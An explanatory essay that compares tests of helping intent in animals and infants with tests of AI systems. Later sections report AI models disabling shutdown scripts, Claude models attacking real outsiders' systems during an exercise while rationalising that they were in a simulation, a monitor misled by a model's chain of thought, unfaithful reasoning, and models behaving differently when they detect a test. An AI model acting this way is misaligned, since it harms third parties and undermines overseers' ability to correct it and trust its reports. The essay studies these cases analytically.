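Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017), in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, gave the two-box test to 34 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans at Leipzig Zoo. Each ape had six trials. When the man had not seen the object being moved, the apes unlocked the box that held it 76.5 per cent of the time on average. When he had seen the move, they unlocked that box 53.1 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

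The apes might have followed a simpler rule, such as "if a person doesn't know where his object is, he is looking for it". A second study tested 29 of the same apes. Some of them saw a man who had no particular belief about where the object was, because he had left while the assistant was still holding it. These apes chose the box with the object 50.1 per cent of the time, compared with 72.0 per cent when the man had a false belief. This counts against the simpler rule. But the man also said different things before he left. In the false-belief condition he told the apes twice that the object was in the box, while in the other condition he told them twice that the box was made of wood. Apes that went by what seemed to interest him might have behaved the same way.

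The apes had learned to unlock boxes for grapes. In the test they got a grape whichever box they unlocked, so the grape can't explain which box they chose, though it may explain why they unlocked one. The experiment is better evidence of whether apes can work out a person's goal than of whether they care if he achieves it.

The same is true of Townrow and Krupenye's *Bonobos Point More for Ignorant than Knowledgeable Social Partners* (2025). A bonobo watched somebody hide a treat under one of three cups. A human partner sat opposite and either saw the hiding or had a screen in the way. The partner then asked where the treat was and waited ten seconds before choosing a cup. If the partner found the treat, the bonobo got to eat it. When the partner had not seen the hiding, the bonobos pointed to the right cup about a second and a half sooner and in about 20 per cent more trials than when the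 partner had.

Excitement about food can't explain this, because there was just as much food when the partner knew where it was. The bonobos seem to have adjusted to what the partner had seen. But they pointed to get a treat for themselves, so the partner was helping them more than they were helping the partner. The study also tested only three bonobos and compared knowledge with ignorance, rather than true belief with false belief.

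Wild chimpanzees have shown something similar without a food reward. In *Wild Chimpanzees Inform Ignorant Group Members of Danger* (2012), Crockford and colleagues put model vipers on paths in a Ugandan forest. Chimpanzees that found one gave more alarm calls when others nearby had not seen it or heard earlier warnings. The callers already knew about the snake, so they were not calling to find out more. They may have wanted to protect the others, or they may have responded to uninformed companions arriving without that aim.

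### What young onlookers make of a mistaken helper

Infants can also be the observers. In *Toddlers’ social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, Woo and Spelke (2022) showed 15-month-olds a puppet show that closely resembles the roadside example. A bear repeatedly reaches for one of two toys, each in its own box, while two rabbits watch. The bear leaves, and a pair of hands swaps the toys. When the bear comes back, one rabbit opens the box that now holds the bear's favourite toy, and the other opens the box that used to hold it.

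If the rabbits saw the swap, the first rabbit, which produced the toy the bear wanted, was the helpful one, and 17 of 22 toddlers reached for it. If the rabbits were away during the swap, the first rabbit gave the bear what it wanted only by accident. The second rabbit was trying to help but was mistaken about the swap, and 19 of 24 toddlers reached for it.

In the first experiment, the boxes were transparent when the rabbits saw the swap and opaque when they missed it, so toddlers might not have realised that the bear wanted the toy and not the box. Woo and Spelke therefore ran a second experiment, over video, in which all the boxes were opaque. The toddlers still looked longer at the well-meaning rabbit, for 58.2 per cent of their looking time when it was right and 57.0 per cent when it was mistaken.

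The toddlers might also have liked the mistaken rabbit because it opened the same box as the bear. So in a third experiment the hands swapped the toys and later swapped them back, and the rabbits saw only the first swap. The mistaken helper now opened the box the bear had not used, and toddlers looked at this rabbit 58.4 per cent of the time. These preferences are small, but they all favour good intentions over good results, although children under four usually judge by results when researchers ask them in words. However, the other rabbit was only unhelpful, not hostile, and a single laboratory ran all three experiments.

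In a famous study, *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants* (2007), Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed infants a wooden shape trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Many people took this as evidence that a moral sense develops very early.

*Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) repeated the study with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 infants chose the helper. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) then repeated it in 37 laboratories on five continents, with Hamlin as one of the researchers. It tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and could include 567 of them. Of those who saw the climber, 49.34 per cent preferred the helper. To check whether infants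 simply like things that move upwards, a control group saw the characters push a lifeless object, and 55.85 per cent preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

This study is much stronger evidence than the original hill experiment, which we should no longer rely on. It doesn't directly contradict Woo and Spelke, who tested older children and used boxes instead of a hill. But if a preference for helpers over hinderers is so hard to find in infants, other laboratories should repeat their result about mistaken helpers before anyone relies much on it.

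Even a reliable preference would be hard to interpret. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues note that measuring which puppet infants reach for doesn't separate what they understand from what they like. If infants don't favour a puppet that helps without knowing the other's goal, they may think it isn't really helping, or they may see no point in making friends with it. It also isn't clear that infants think the puppet in front of them is the character from the show.

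In 2025 experiments, Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues showed preschoolers two characters that did much the same thing, but only one made another character's task easier. The children said that this one had helped. But when the researchers asked preschoolers to help somebody, the children did not choose the option that saved the most effort. A child can know what helping is and still do it badly, so inefficient help is not a reliable sign that the child doesn't care.

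Infants may also draw narrower conclusions from an act of help than adults do. In *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, 14- and 15-month-olds saw one character help an individual and another character hinder that individual. They expected the helper, and not the hinderer, to help the same individual in a new situation, but had no such expectation when the individual receiving help was new. In terms of the earlier utility function, they seem to have inferred the weight, w, that one character gives to a particular other, rather than a general kindness. This is sensible, since someone who helps a friend may not help a stranger.

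### Rats that free their cage-mates

It is less clear what rats believe about another rat's situation, or whether they represent its goal at all. In *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats* (2011), Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason put one rat in an arena with a cage-mate trapped in a plastic tube. Only the free rat could open the tube, by pushing the door from outside. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open it, compared with 5 of 40 in control conditions, such as when the tube was empty or held a toy rat. This rules out simple curiosity about tubes and doors. When a second tube held chocolate, the rats typically opened both and left some of the chocolate for the cage-mate.

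The free rat might have opened the door because it wanted company. To check this, the researchers changed the tube so that it released the trapped rat into a separate arena, and the free rats continued to open the door. But these rats had already learned that opening the door led to contact, and may have carried on out of habit. In *Desire for Social Contact, Not Empathy, May Explain "Rescue" Behavior in Rats* (2014), Silberberg and colleagues tested separate release first. Their rats showed little sign of learning to free a cage-mate into a separate compartment, but did learn once opening the door brought the two together.

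Sato, Tan, Tate and Okada tested the same explanation another way in *Rats Demonstrate Helping Behavior Toward a Soaked Conspecific* (2015). They put one rat in a pool of water, which rats dislike, and let a cage-mate open a door to the dry side. The rats quickly learned to open it, but didn't when the other rat was dry. A rat that wanted only company would have opened the door in both cases. Rats that had been in the water themselves learned faster. When another door led to food, the rats usually opened the door for their cage-mate first.

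The rats could also have been relieving their own distress. A trapped or wet rat may be unpleasant to be near, and they may have opened the door just to make that stop. In *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* (2016), Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues gave some rats a drug that reduces anxiety. These rats still opened a tube to get chocolate, so they were able to open it, but they didn't free a trapped cage-mate. This suggests that a rat has to be upset itself to free another.

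That finding alone doesn't show that the rat is acting only for its own sake, since people who help are often upset too. A better test gives the rat an easier way to relieve its distress. Carvalheiro and colleagues did this in *Helping Behavior in Rats When an Escape Alternative Is Present* (2019) by adding a dark compartment where the free rat could get away from the cage-mate. All but one of the rats that could leave still learned to open the tube, but they took longer than rats with nowhere to go. So the wish to escape seems to explain some of the behaviour, but probably not all of it.

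These experiments vary the recipient's need, the chance of contact and the helper's distress, but not what the free rat believes about the cage-mate's goal. The full roadside test would need a cage-mate that was sometimes better off inside the tube, for instance because it was sheltered there from something unpleasant in the arena. A rat that was trying to help would then leave the door closed, as long as it could tell that the tube was a shelter. A rat that simply responds to a trapped companion would open it anyway.

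### Ants and unconscious mice

Ants can free a trapped nestmate by targeting what holds it. In *Ants, Cataglyphis cursor, Use Precisely Directed Rescue Behavior to Free Entrapped Relatives* (2009), Nowbahari, Scohier, Durand and Hollis tied an ant down with a nylon thread and partly buried it in sand. Its nestmates dug around it, carried sand away, pulled at its legs and then bit the thread. General excitement would have led them to bit and dig at random, so it can't explain why they concentrated on the thread. The ants did not rescue ants from other colonies, or nestmates that the researchers had chilled until they stopped moving. The smell of a nestmate was therefore not enough to prompt a rescue, and the victim probably had to signal in some way.

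A signal of this kind can be very simple. In *Saving the Injured* (2017), Frank and colleagues studied African ants that carry home nestmates injured in raids on termites. They traced the response partly to two sulphur compounds that the injured ants give off.

An ant whose behaviour depends on one cue can also be badly wrong about a nestmate. In a 1958 experiment, the biologist Edward O. Wilson and two colleagues daubed live ants with oleic acid, which builds up in dead ones. Other workers picked them up and carried them, still kicking, to the colony's refuse pile. The workers falsely believed that these ants were dead, in the minimal sense in which a route-planning program has beliefs. The kicking was plain evidence that the ants were alive, but it didn't change what the workers did. Rescuing ants bite precisely, but if they are as unresponsive to evidence as these workers, they are not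 trying to help.

In 2025 several laboratories reported that mice tend unconscious companions. In one study, *Reviving-Like Prosocial Behavior in Response to Unconscious or Dead Conspecifics in Rodents*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues put a mouse in a cage with an anaesthetised partner. The mouse first sniffed and groomed its partner, then bit its mouth and pulled its tongue. Pulling the tongue opened the airway, and partners that received this treatment recovered sooner. When the researchers put a small object in the partner's mouth, the mouse removed it in about 80 per cent of tests.

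The mice did more of this for familiar partners than for strangers, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if they were curious about something new. The forceful actions began only after the partner had been unresponsive for some time and stopped when it started moving again, so ordinary grooming or aggression doesn't explain them well either. But a mouse that just wanted company again would behave in much the same way.

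The mice also did this to dead partners, which it could not help. They may have mistakenly believed the partner was alive and tried to revive it, or they may have a fixed response to any companion that doesn't move. A researcher could test between these explanations by letting a mouse learn that a particular partner will not recover, then seeing whether it stops sooner with that partner than with one that usually wakes up.

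### Defining help by its effects

Biologists often avoid these questions by defining helping without mentioning minds. *Social Semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) sets out the standard approach, which classifies social behaviour by its effect on the *fitness* of the actor and the recipient, roughly the number of surviving offspring each has over its lifetime. Behaviour is mutually beneficial if both gain, altruistic if the recipient gains and the actor loses, selfish if the actor gains and the recipient loses, and spiteful if both lose.

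Altruism in this sense can evolve if the recipient is likely to carry the same genes. According to Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours it when

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the actor gives up, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* measures how closely they are related. For full siblings, *r* is usually 0.5. If a bird gives up one chick of its own to raise three more of its sister's, *rb* is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so selection favours helping.

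West, Griffin and Gardner count behaviour as cooperation only if natural selection favoured it at least partly because it benefits the recipient. Elephant dung is very good for dung beetles, but producing it isn't cooperation, because elephants don't do it for the beetles. The "because" in this definition plays the same part as the one in the minimal definition of trying to help, but here it refers to how the behaviour benefited recipients in the past, and nobody has to believe anything.

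*Is There Teaching in Nonhuman Animals?* (Caro and Hauser, 1992) similarly defines an animal as teaching if it changes its behaviour only when a naive animal is present, is worse off for doing so or at least gains nothing immediately, and the naive animal learns something sooner or better as a result. The teacher doesn't have to know that the pupil is ignorant, or intend it to learn.

Wild meerkats meet this definition, according to Thornton and McAuliffe's *Teaching in Wild Meerkats* (2006). Meerkats eat scorpions, which can be dangerous to pups. Adults bring the youngest pups dead scorpions, then live ones with the sting removed, and later intact ones. To see whether the pups learned from this, the researchers gave some pups live, stingless scorpions for three days and others dead scorpions or boiled egg. The pups that had practised on live scorpions handled them better afterwards.

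Thornton and McAuliffe also found that the adults respond to the pups' calls. When they played recordings of older pups begging to a group with young pups, the adults brought more live prey. When they played young pups' calls to a group with older pups, the adults brought more dead prey. This was in effect a belief intervention, and it turned the adults into mistaken helpers that gave young pups food they weren't ready for. The adults could still see the real pups, but they went by the calls. A rule that links calls to prey is enough to explain the teaching, without supposing that the adults were thinking about what the pups knew.

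### Cells, trees and rainforests

The biological definition of helping is based on fitness, so it applies to anything that reproduces. When food runs out, the single-celled amoebae of the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* gather into a slug, which then becomes a stalk with spores on top. About a fifth of the cells die to form the stalk, which lifts the others to where they can spread. The stalk cells aren't trying to help the spores, but by this definition they do, because they raise the spores' fitness and selection favoured their behaviour for that reason.

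It's unclear how the definition applies to a rainforest, because a forest doesn't have offspring the way a tree does and so has no fitness to raise. Some AI researchers have argued that "help the rainforest" means something only if we treat the forest as pursuing a goal. A tree takes in water and produces seeds in a way that would hardly happen by chance, so we can treat doing this as its goal and help it succeed. If nothing similar is true of the forest, "helping" it may just mean doing what environmentalists want, which helps the environmentalists.

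Others reply that anyone can help a tree by watering it and clearing parasites off its bark, without deciding whether it has goals. But the parasites are alive too, and clearing them away helps only the tree. A rainforest's interests are harder to identify. A strangler fig, for example, grows by smothering the tree that supports it, and both are part of the forest.

Since 1856, scientists at Rothamsted in England have fertilised some plots of a hay meadow and not others. The fertilised plots generally produce more hay but have fewer kinds of plant. Whether fertiliser helps the meadow depends on whether we measure growth or variety, and the meadow's behaviour doesn't obviously favour either. So helping does seem to need some standard for what is better for the recipient. The standard doesn't have to be a goal that the recipient has in mind, since we can help a tree or a sleeping baby. But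 if people have to supply the whole standard, it is misleading to say that they are helping the meadow.

Someone can still be trying to help a rainforest, since a helper can be wrong about the recipient's goal. A person who plants trees because they believe the forest as a whole is striving to survive is trying to help it, even if the forest isn't striving for anything.

### What selected function leaves out

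The *selected function* of a behaviour is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. This concept can partly replace the idea of trying, because a behaviour can fail to perform its function. Adult meerkats normally prepare pups to feed themselves by bringing them prey, but a misleading signal led the adults to bring live scorpions to young pups. We can therefore loosely call this a failed attempt at teaching, and distinguish it from behaviour that selection favoured because it harms others. Similarly, a reed warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick benefits the chick, but the function of the warbler's feeding is to raise its own young.

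Another advantage of function is that biologists can study it in animals whose beliefs they can't discover. An experimenter can measure whether pups learn faster, or whether an ant escapes, without knowing what the helper is thinking.

But helping someone achieve their goals doesn't always raise their fitness. A friend who helps a woman get contraception may lower her fitness, and a nurse who gives a dying man morphine doesn't raise his, yet both are plainly trying to help. A definition based on fitness also has trouble with help too new to have its own selected function, such as mending a neighbour's computer. A biologist could say that the helper's general tendency to cooperate has a function, but this doesn't tell us whether he was mending the computer or secretly copying the neighbour's passwords.

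A selected function explains why a kind of behaviour became common in a population. The biggest drawback of relying on it is that it can't explain why two animals with the same inherited tendencies act differently, or predict what either would do if it learned something new. The helper and the hinderer at the roadside belong to the same species and have much the same evolutionary history, so we can't use what selection favoured in their ancestors to work out which of them sent the traveller to the ferry for her own good.

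## How can it be tested in AI systems?

To help someone who is mistaken, an AI system has to notice the mistake. If it can't, it will often look careless or obstructive even when it is trying to help. So before asking why an AI system did harm, it helps to know how well such systems keep track of what people believe.

### Noticing that someone is mistaken

*MindHelper* tests whether a robot in a simulated home can step in only when someone needs help, for instance when David's false belief about the apple keeps him from finding it. The benchmark measures how often the robot steps in at the right time when help is needed, and how often it stays out of the way when nobody needs help. The researchers also watched recordings to see whether the robot completed the task.

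| System | Steps in when needed | Keeps out of the way otherwise | Completes the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.59% | 99.51% | 3.80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 86.61% | 2.25% |
| OneThinker (a video-reasoning model) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| MindClaw (the researchers' own system) | 35.71% | 99.90% | 14.36% |

OneThinker never got in the way because it never did anything. A low score here is better evidence of poor ability than of ill will, though someone living in the house might conclude that OneThinker didn't care whether David found his apple.

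MindClaw relies on a table that lists where each object is and where each person thinks it is. When the researchers removed the table, the robot completed no tasks. Even with the table, it missed nearly two-thirds of the occasions when it should have stepped in.

A system can also tell people how to help each other. *ProToM* (Bortoletto, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that watches two players with separate goals and sends one of them a message when doing so would save the pair enough time. The program infers the players' goals by inverse planning. In one of its two test games, a version of the cooking game Overcooked, players can see only the room they are in, so the program also keeps several guesses about what each player believes is in the other rooms.

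With ProToM sending messages to simulated players, every pair finished this game, and the average speed-up was 1.17 (a speed-up of 1 means a game takes half as long as it would with no messages). With Gemini 2.5 Pro sending the messages, 95 per cent of pairs finished, but the speed-up was only 0.20. Nine pairs of people then played, and they finished every game with ProToM's advice. GPT-4o's advice slowed them down, and they finished two-thirds of their games with it. The researchers chose GPT-4o, a fairly old model by then, because newer reasoning models took too long to reply.

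ProToM adds up the steps that both players take, so it would recommend a favour that took one player four extra steps and saved the other eight. It is trying to help the pair, which is not always the same as trying to help the player who gets the message.

Language models can fail to recognize a user's belief even when the user states it outright. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun et al., 2025) tested 24 models on simple questions about stated beliefs. If a user says she believes the bridge is standing and asks whether she believes it, the right answer is yes, even if the bridge is down. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 per cent when the belief was true to 64.4 per cent when it was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent.

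The newer models in the study did much better with a third person's false belief (95 per cent) than with the user's own (62.6 per cent). So they can represent a false belief, but when a user holds one, they seem to correct the fact instead of answering the question. A model might do that because it is trying to help, but it could still be a poor helper to someone whose plans depend on the belief, since it has lost track of what she will do next. All these models are more than a year old, and later ones may do better.

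An assistant that detects a false belief also needs to know what to do about it. In *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind*, Shvo and colleagues (2022) programmed Pepper, a humanoid robot, to compare the plan a person seems to be following with one that would work. (*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others.) In one scenario, Alice puts a bowl in a cabinet and leaves, and Bob moves it to another cabinet. When Alice returns and takes out a can of soup, Pepper infers that she wants to make soup and will look for the bowl in the wrong place. Pepper can tell her where the bowl is or move it back.

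An earlier version of the method required only that the robot remove any disagreement between its beliefs and Alice's about which plans would work. Pepper could have done this without helping her, by telling her that the bowl had left the first cabinet and then moving it out of the second. Pepper and Alice would then have agreed, correctly, that neither plan would work. Shvo and colleagues therefore required that at least one plan should work, as far as the robot knows, and that Alice should know about it.

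Eighty people watched videos of Pepper in three scenarios, and in each one they rated the robot as significantly more helpful when it had this reasoning than when its reasoning was deficient. The researchers staged the physical actions, at one point putting a phone charger in Pepper's hand, so the ratings reflect the robot's choices rather than its dexterity.

Their simulations also included a robot with false beliefs, which could send a person to the wrong room for a medical kit. It was designed with the same goal as the well-informed robot, so it was a mistaken helper, and anyone could confirm this by reading its program. A large language model's goals come from training, so they aren't written down in that way.

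*ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) describes a wide gap between how scientists and engineers understand theory of mind in machines. A narrower test is enough for recognising help. It checks whether a system changes what it does when only a person's belief changes. MindClaw sometimes passes this test, but a hinderer needs the same ability, so passing doesn't show whether a system is trying to help.

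### Self-preservation or a muddled instruction?

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave language models a series of simple maths problems. It warned them that the computer might shut down partway through, and asked them to let this happen. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, disabled the shutdown so they could carry on. Many people took this as a sign that AI systems were starting to protect themselves.

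In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind tested whether ambiguous instructions, rather than self-preservation, explained the resistance to shutdown. When they read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning, the model seemed to be trying to finish the problems, which its instructions also asked it to do. They rewrote the instructions to make clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing. The resistance disappeared in Gemini 2.5 Pro and in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

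This belief intervention changed what the models had reason to believe about their users' wishes without changing the shutdown itself. A model that resisted because it had misread those wishes should stop resisting, as these models did, while one with a strong wish to keep running should keep resisting. The result doesn't rule out that the models had a weak wish to keep running, which a clear order might outweigh, or that they obeyed because they recognised a test.

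*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade, reports that some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97 per cent of the time, even when explicitly told not to. Ambiguous instructions are unlikely to explain that, but self-preservation may not be the cause either, because a model that gives too much weight to finishing its task would do the same.

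Telling the model in its instructions that another computer will finish the problems after the shutdown could separate these two explanations. A model whose only goal was to have the problems finished would then have no reason to resist, but one whose goal was to keep running still would.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, addresses this sort of confusion. It compares research on AI "scheming", the secret pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, and admirers thought she had invented a name for it. She may have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace's team later studied film of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that much of his signing copied or responded to his teachers' signs.

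Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in some work on scheming. It relies on striking anecdotes, often has no control condition, lacks a clear theory of what scheming is, and describes what models do in words that assume a human-like motive. They conclude that much of the evidence wouldn't show scheming even if it occurred, but not that AI systems can't scheme.

Researchers who study scheming can reasonably reply that a safety test may only need to show that a model can do something dangerous, and one clear case is enough for that. If a model breaks into someone's computer, the owner is harmed just as much if the model was confused. This justifies using the anecdotes as evidence of danger, but not of motive. To learn about motive, a researcher has to compare what the model does with what it would have done if it had believed something else.

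### Correcting the belief

The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 let investigators make that comparison on real harm. Anthropic's September assessment looked closely at three Claude models: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. As an exercise, each had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information, but ended up attacking outsiders' systems over an internet connection it had been told it didn't have.

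If a false belief caused the harm, correcting the belief should have prevented it. The investigators went back to chosen moments in the records, edited the model's most recent input or reasoning, and ran it from that point many times. The table shows how often the model continued with the harmful action.

| Model | What the investigators added | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was a real business | 69% | 67% |
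| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target's system forbidding access | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the user forbidding access | 69% | 0% |
| Research model | A thought that the target was real | 94.5% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the server was real | About 45% | 0% |

When the investigators interrupted Opus 4.7 to ask, it said 89 per cent of the time that its target was real, but 75 per cent of the time it also said it had permission. Its false belief was about permission, which is why evidence that the business was real did not change its behaviour, while a notice forbidding access changed it a great deal. After the notice, most of its remaining activity was reading, such as browsing public pages. When asked who had given permission, it admitted every time that nobody had.

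This is close to a mistaken helper who failed to check. In reruns of key moments, Opus 4.7 raised the question of permission only 1.5 per cent of the time. One easy question made it see the problem, so it could have asked itself that question.

When its assigned target went offline, the research model did spend a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, but it wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Later it recognised a real company's name and stopped. In another rerun, the investigators told it that it could give up without penalty if its environment had failed. It then abandoned the task every time, within four steps of finding its target offline. An agent trying to hinder would have had no reason to take this way out. The model seems to have been trying to finish an exercise, and to have looked for other targets partly because it saw no acceptable way to stop.

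Mythos 5 is the hardest case. Adding signs of a real internet just before it committed to its plan raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but did not make it less likely to go ahead. Only a plain statement stopped it, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan in 22 per cent of runs.

An agent can sensibly go ahead when it doubts that the people it might harm are real, and stop when it is certain they are, depending on how much weight it gives the harm. Suppose the model considers harming real outsiders *H* times as bad as failing the exercise. If it thinks the chance that they are real is *q*, it goes ahead when *qH* is less than 1. At one point Mythos 5 put *q* at 5 per cent and continued, so *H* was less than 20. It stopped when *q* was effectively 1, so *H* was more than 1. By its own figures, it gave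 outsiders some weight, but far less than most people would think they deserved compared with a practice exercise.

However, its estimates changed under questioning. When the questioner asked why it was continuing despite a 5 per cent chance, it lowered its estimate to 2 per cent or less. It had received no new information about the target, only a question that made its conduct harder to justify. In 56 per cent of such exchanges, it admitted some chance of real harm and then said there was none. It stopped or scaled back in only 7 per cent.

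An agent that wanted to hurt the victims would have become more eager to attack on learning that they were real, but none of the three models did. Anthropic also found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. The remaining explanations are that a model made an honest mistake or that it held a false belief because it wanted to finish.

### Was the belief an honest one?

The strongest evidence for bias comes from comparing the same model in two situations. The investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated evidence as real in its reasoning for only 1 per cent of its actions. For the research model, in the period when it was deliberating about whether the evidence was real, the figures were 66 and 31 per cent.

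Not all of this gap is bias, because the copies hadn't read the instructions saying there was no internet access, and the original model was right to give those instructions some weight. Anthropic also points out that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may have learned to assume they are in one.

But a model should revise even a reasonable starting assumption as evidence builds up. Suppose it starts out 99 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, then sees something four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. It should still be about 96 per cent sure. After four such independent observations, though, the odds that the internet is real are 256 to 99, or about 72 per cent. Over more than 1,800 actions, Mythos 5 explained the signs away one at a time and never ran a systematic test, although it was searching for real money and real phone numbers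 to carry out its plan.

Its answers also shifted with things that had no bearing on whether the internet was real. It admitted possible harm 13 per cent of the time when asked normally, and 27 per cent when the question came as a private note that its operators wouldn't read. Shortly after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88 per cent of answers. After 250 actions, this had fallen to about 15 per cent, though the evidence had grown stronger.

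A training experiment supports the same conclusion. It compared Mythos 5 with a version trained on a wider range of alignment exercises, such as impossible tasks where only accepting failure was rewarded. The median score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 with 10 the most biased, was 4 for Mythos 5 and 2 for the other version. If practice at accepting failure makes a model more honest about evidence, the wish to succeed was probably distorting its beliefs.

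Outside critics had pushed for this harsher verdict. In July, some objected that Anthropic had taken the models' written reasoning at face value. They suggested inserting contrary thoughts and examining internal states, as the investigators later did. Others found the original account plausible and thought Mythos 5 cared about outsiders but was confused. One of them proposed a server that would truthfully tell any model whether it was on the public internet, with a rule that models must ask the server before attacking anything. A confused model would ask and then stop, while a model looking for an excuse might find reasons to distrust the answer.

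Another criticism is that "what did the model believe?" may be the wrong question. Training pushes a model both to finish its tasks and to give acceptable reasons, and "this is only a simulation" lets it do both. An accurate reading of its internal states might then show that it sincerely believed it was in a simulation. It would still be like Clifford's shipowner, whose wish to see his ship sail led him to believe sincerely that it was safe. This seems the best description of Mythos 5, and it doesn't require showing that the model lied.

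The verdict still comes from the company that built the models, and it relied heavily on other AI models to classify their answers. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigate independently. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a UK AI Security Institute test. The testers had given it internet access on purpose, so a false instruction about access can't explain those actions.

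### Running the same moment again

If researchers have an AI model and a record of what it had seen, they can return it to the moment before it made a choice, which they can't do with a toddler choosing a box. Because the model's choices are partly random, rerunning that moment many times shows which choices are typical.

Rerunning a model from the same point can show that a single run was misleading. In July the research model's decision to stop looked like a reassuring sign that it cared about real victims. When the investigators reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If each set of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43 per cent of the time. If the chances weren't independent, it might have gone on indefinitely. When the investigators replaced the real company's name with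 a fictional one, it never stopped, so the real name did have an effect, though not a very reliable one.

Reruns also have weaknesses. A rerun that starts partway through includes everything the model has already done, and models tend to carry on as they began. When the investigators reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent if it had taken three more steps since. An observer could mistake this tendency to carry on for a settled goal. In the longer reruns, another Claude model also made up the internet's replies, so a model that called its surroundings simulated was now correct.

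Outsiders usually need the developer's help to do reruns. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident and try to reproduce the behaviour. When METR examined an attack by OpenAI's agents earlier in 2026, it could not run the model mainly responsible.

### Reading the reasoning

Most current models write out their reasoning before they act, in a *chain of thought*, which no animal does. But the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that led to its action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answers into test questions. When the hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

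Training can make this worse. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the process that scores a model's work during training. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. If a model is rewarded partly for how its reasoning looks, it may learn to write reasoning that looks good regardless of what it then does.

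Stated reasons can also mislead an automatic monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 record, the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about 50 per cent. The monitor had accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. In this case, an observer would have judged better from the behaviour alone than from the behaviour and the explanation together.

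### Looking inside

Investigators can also examine a model's internal activity as it works. For Mythos 5, they used a tool that translates patterns in this activity into sentences. Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated during 234 of its actions, but for 44 of these (19 per cent) the translation indicated that the surroundings were real. Another tool showed that internal patterns linked to words such as "perhaps" were slightly more common when the model was calling its surroundings simulated than in comparable text (11.6 against 8.2 per cent).

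These results are weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't write down. The translating tool's output can include fabrications. It also described some of the model's answers as building a justification for continuing, which may mean that the model was rationalising or only that the text argued for continuing. Anthropic treats the internal evidence as inconclusive and trusts the written reasoning and follow-up answers more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But biased reasoning distorts those most directly. The edited reruns deserve more weight than either, since they show what the model does when the evidence changes, without relying on its account of itself.

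### Models that recognise a test

Language models, unlike most animals, can often detect that they are in an experiment. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from ordinary use. Given one test and one example of ordinary use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

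Models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) edited models' reasoning to add or remove the thought that they were in a test, and found that models acted covertly less often when they had that thought. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes a similar experiment on internal states, in which suppressing patterns linked to recognising a test somewhat increased harmful behaviour in some situations. Researchers can therefore already switch off an agent's awareness of a test in a rough way, though suppressing these patterns may also affect other things.

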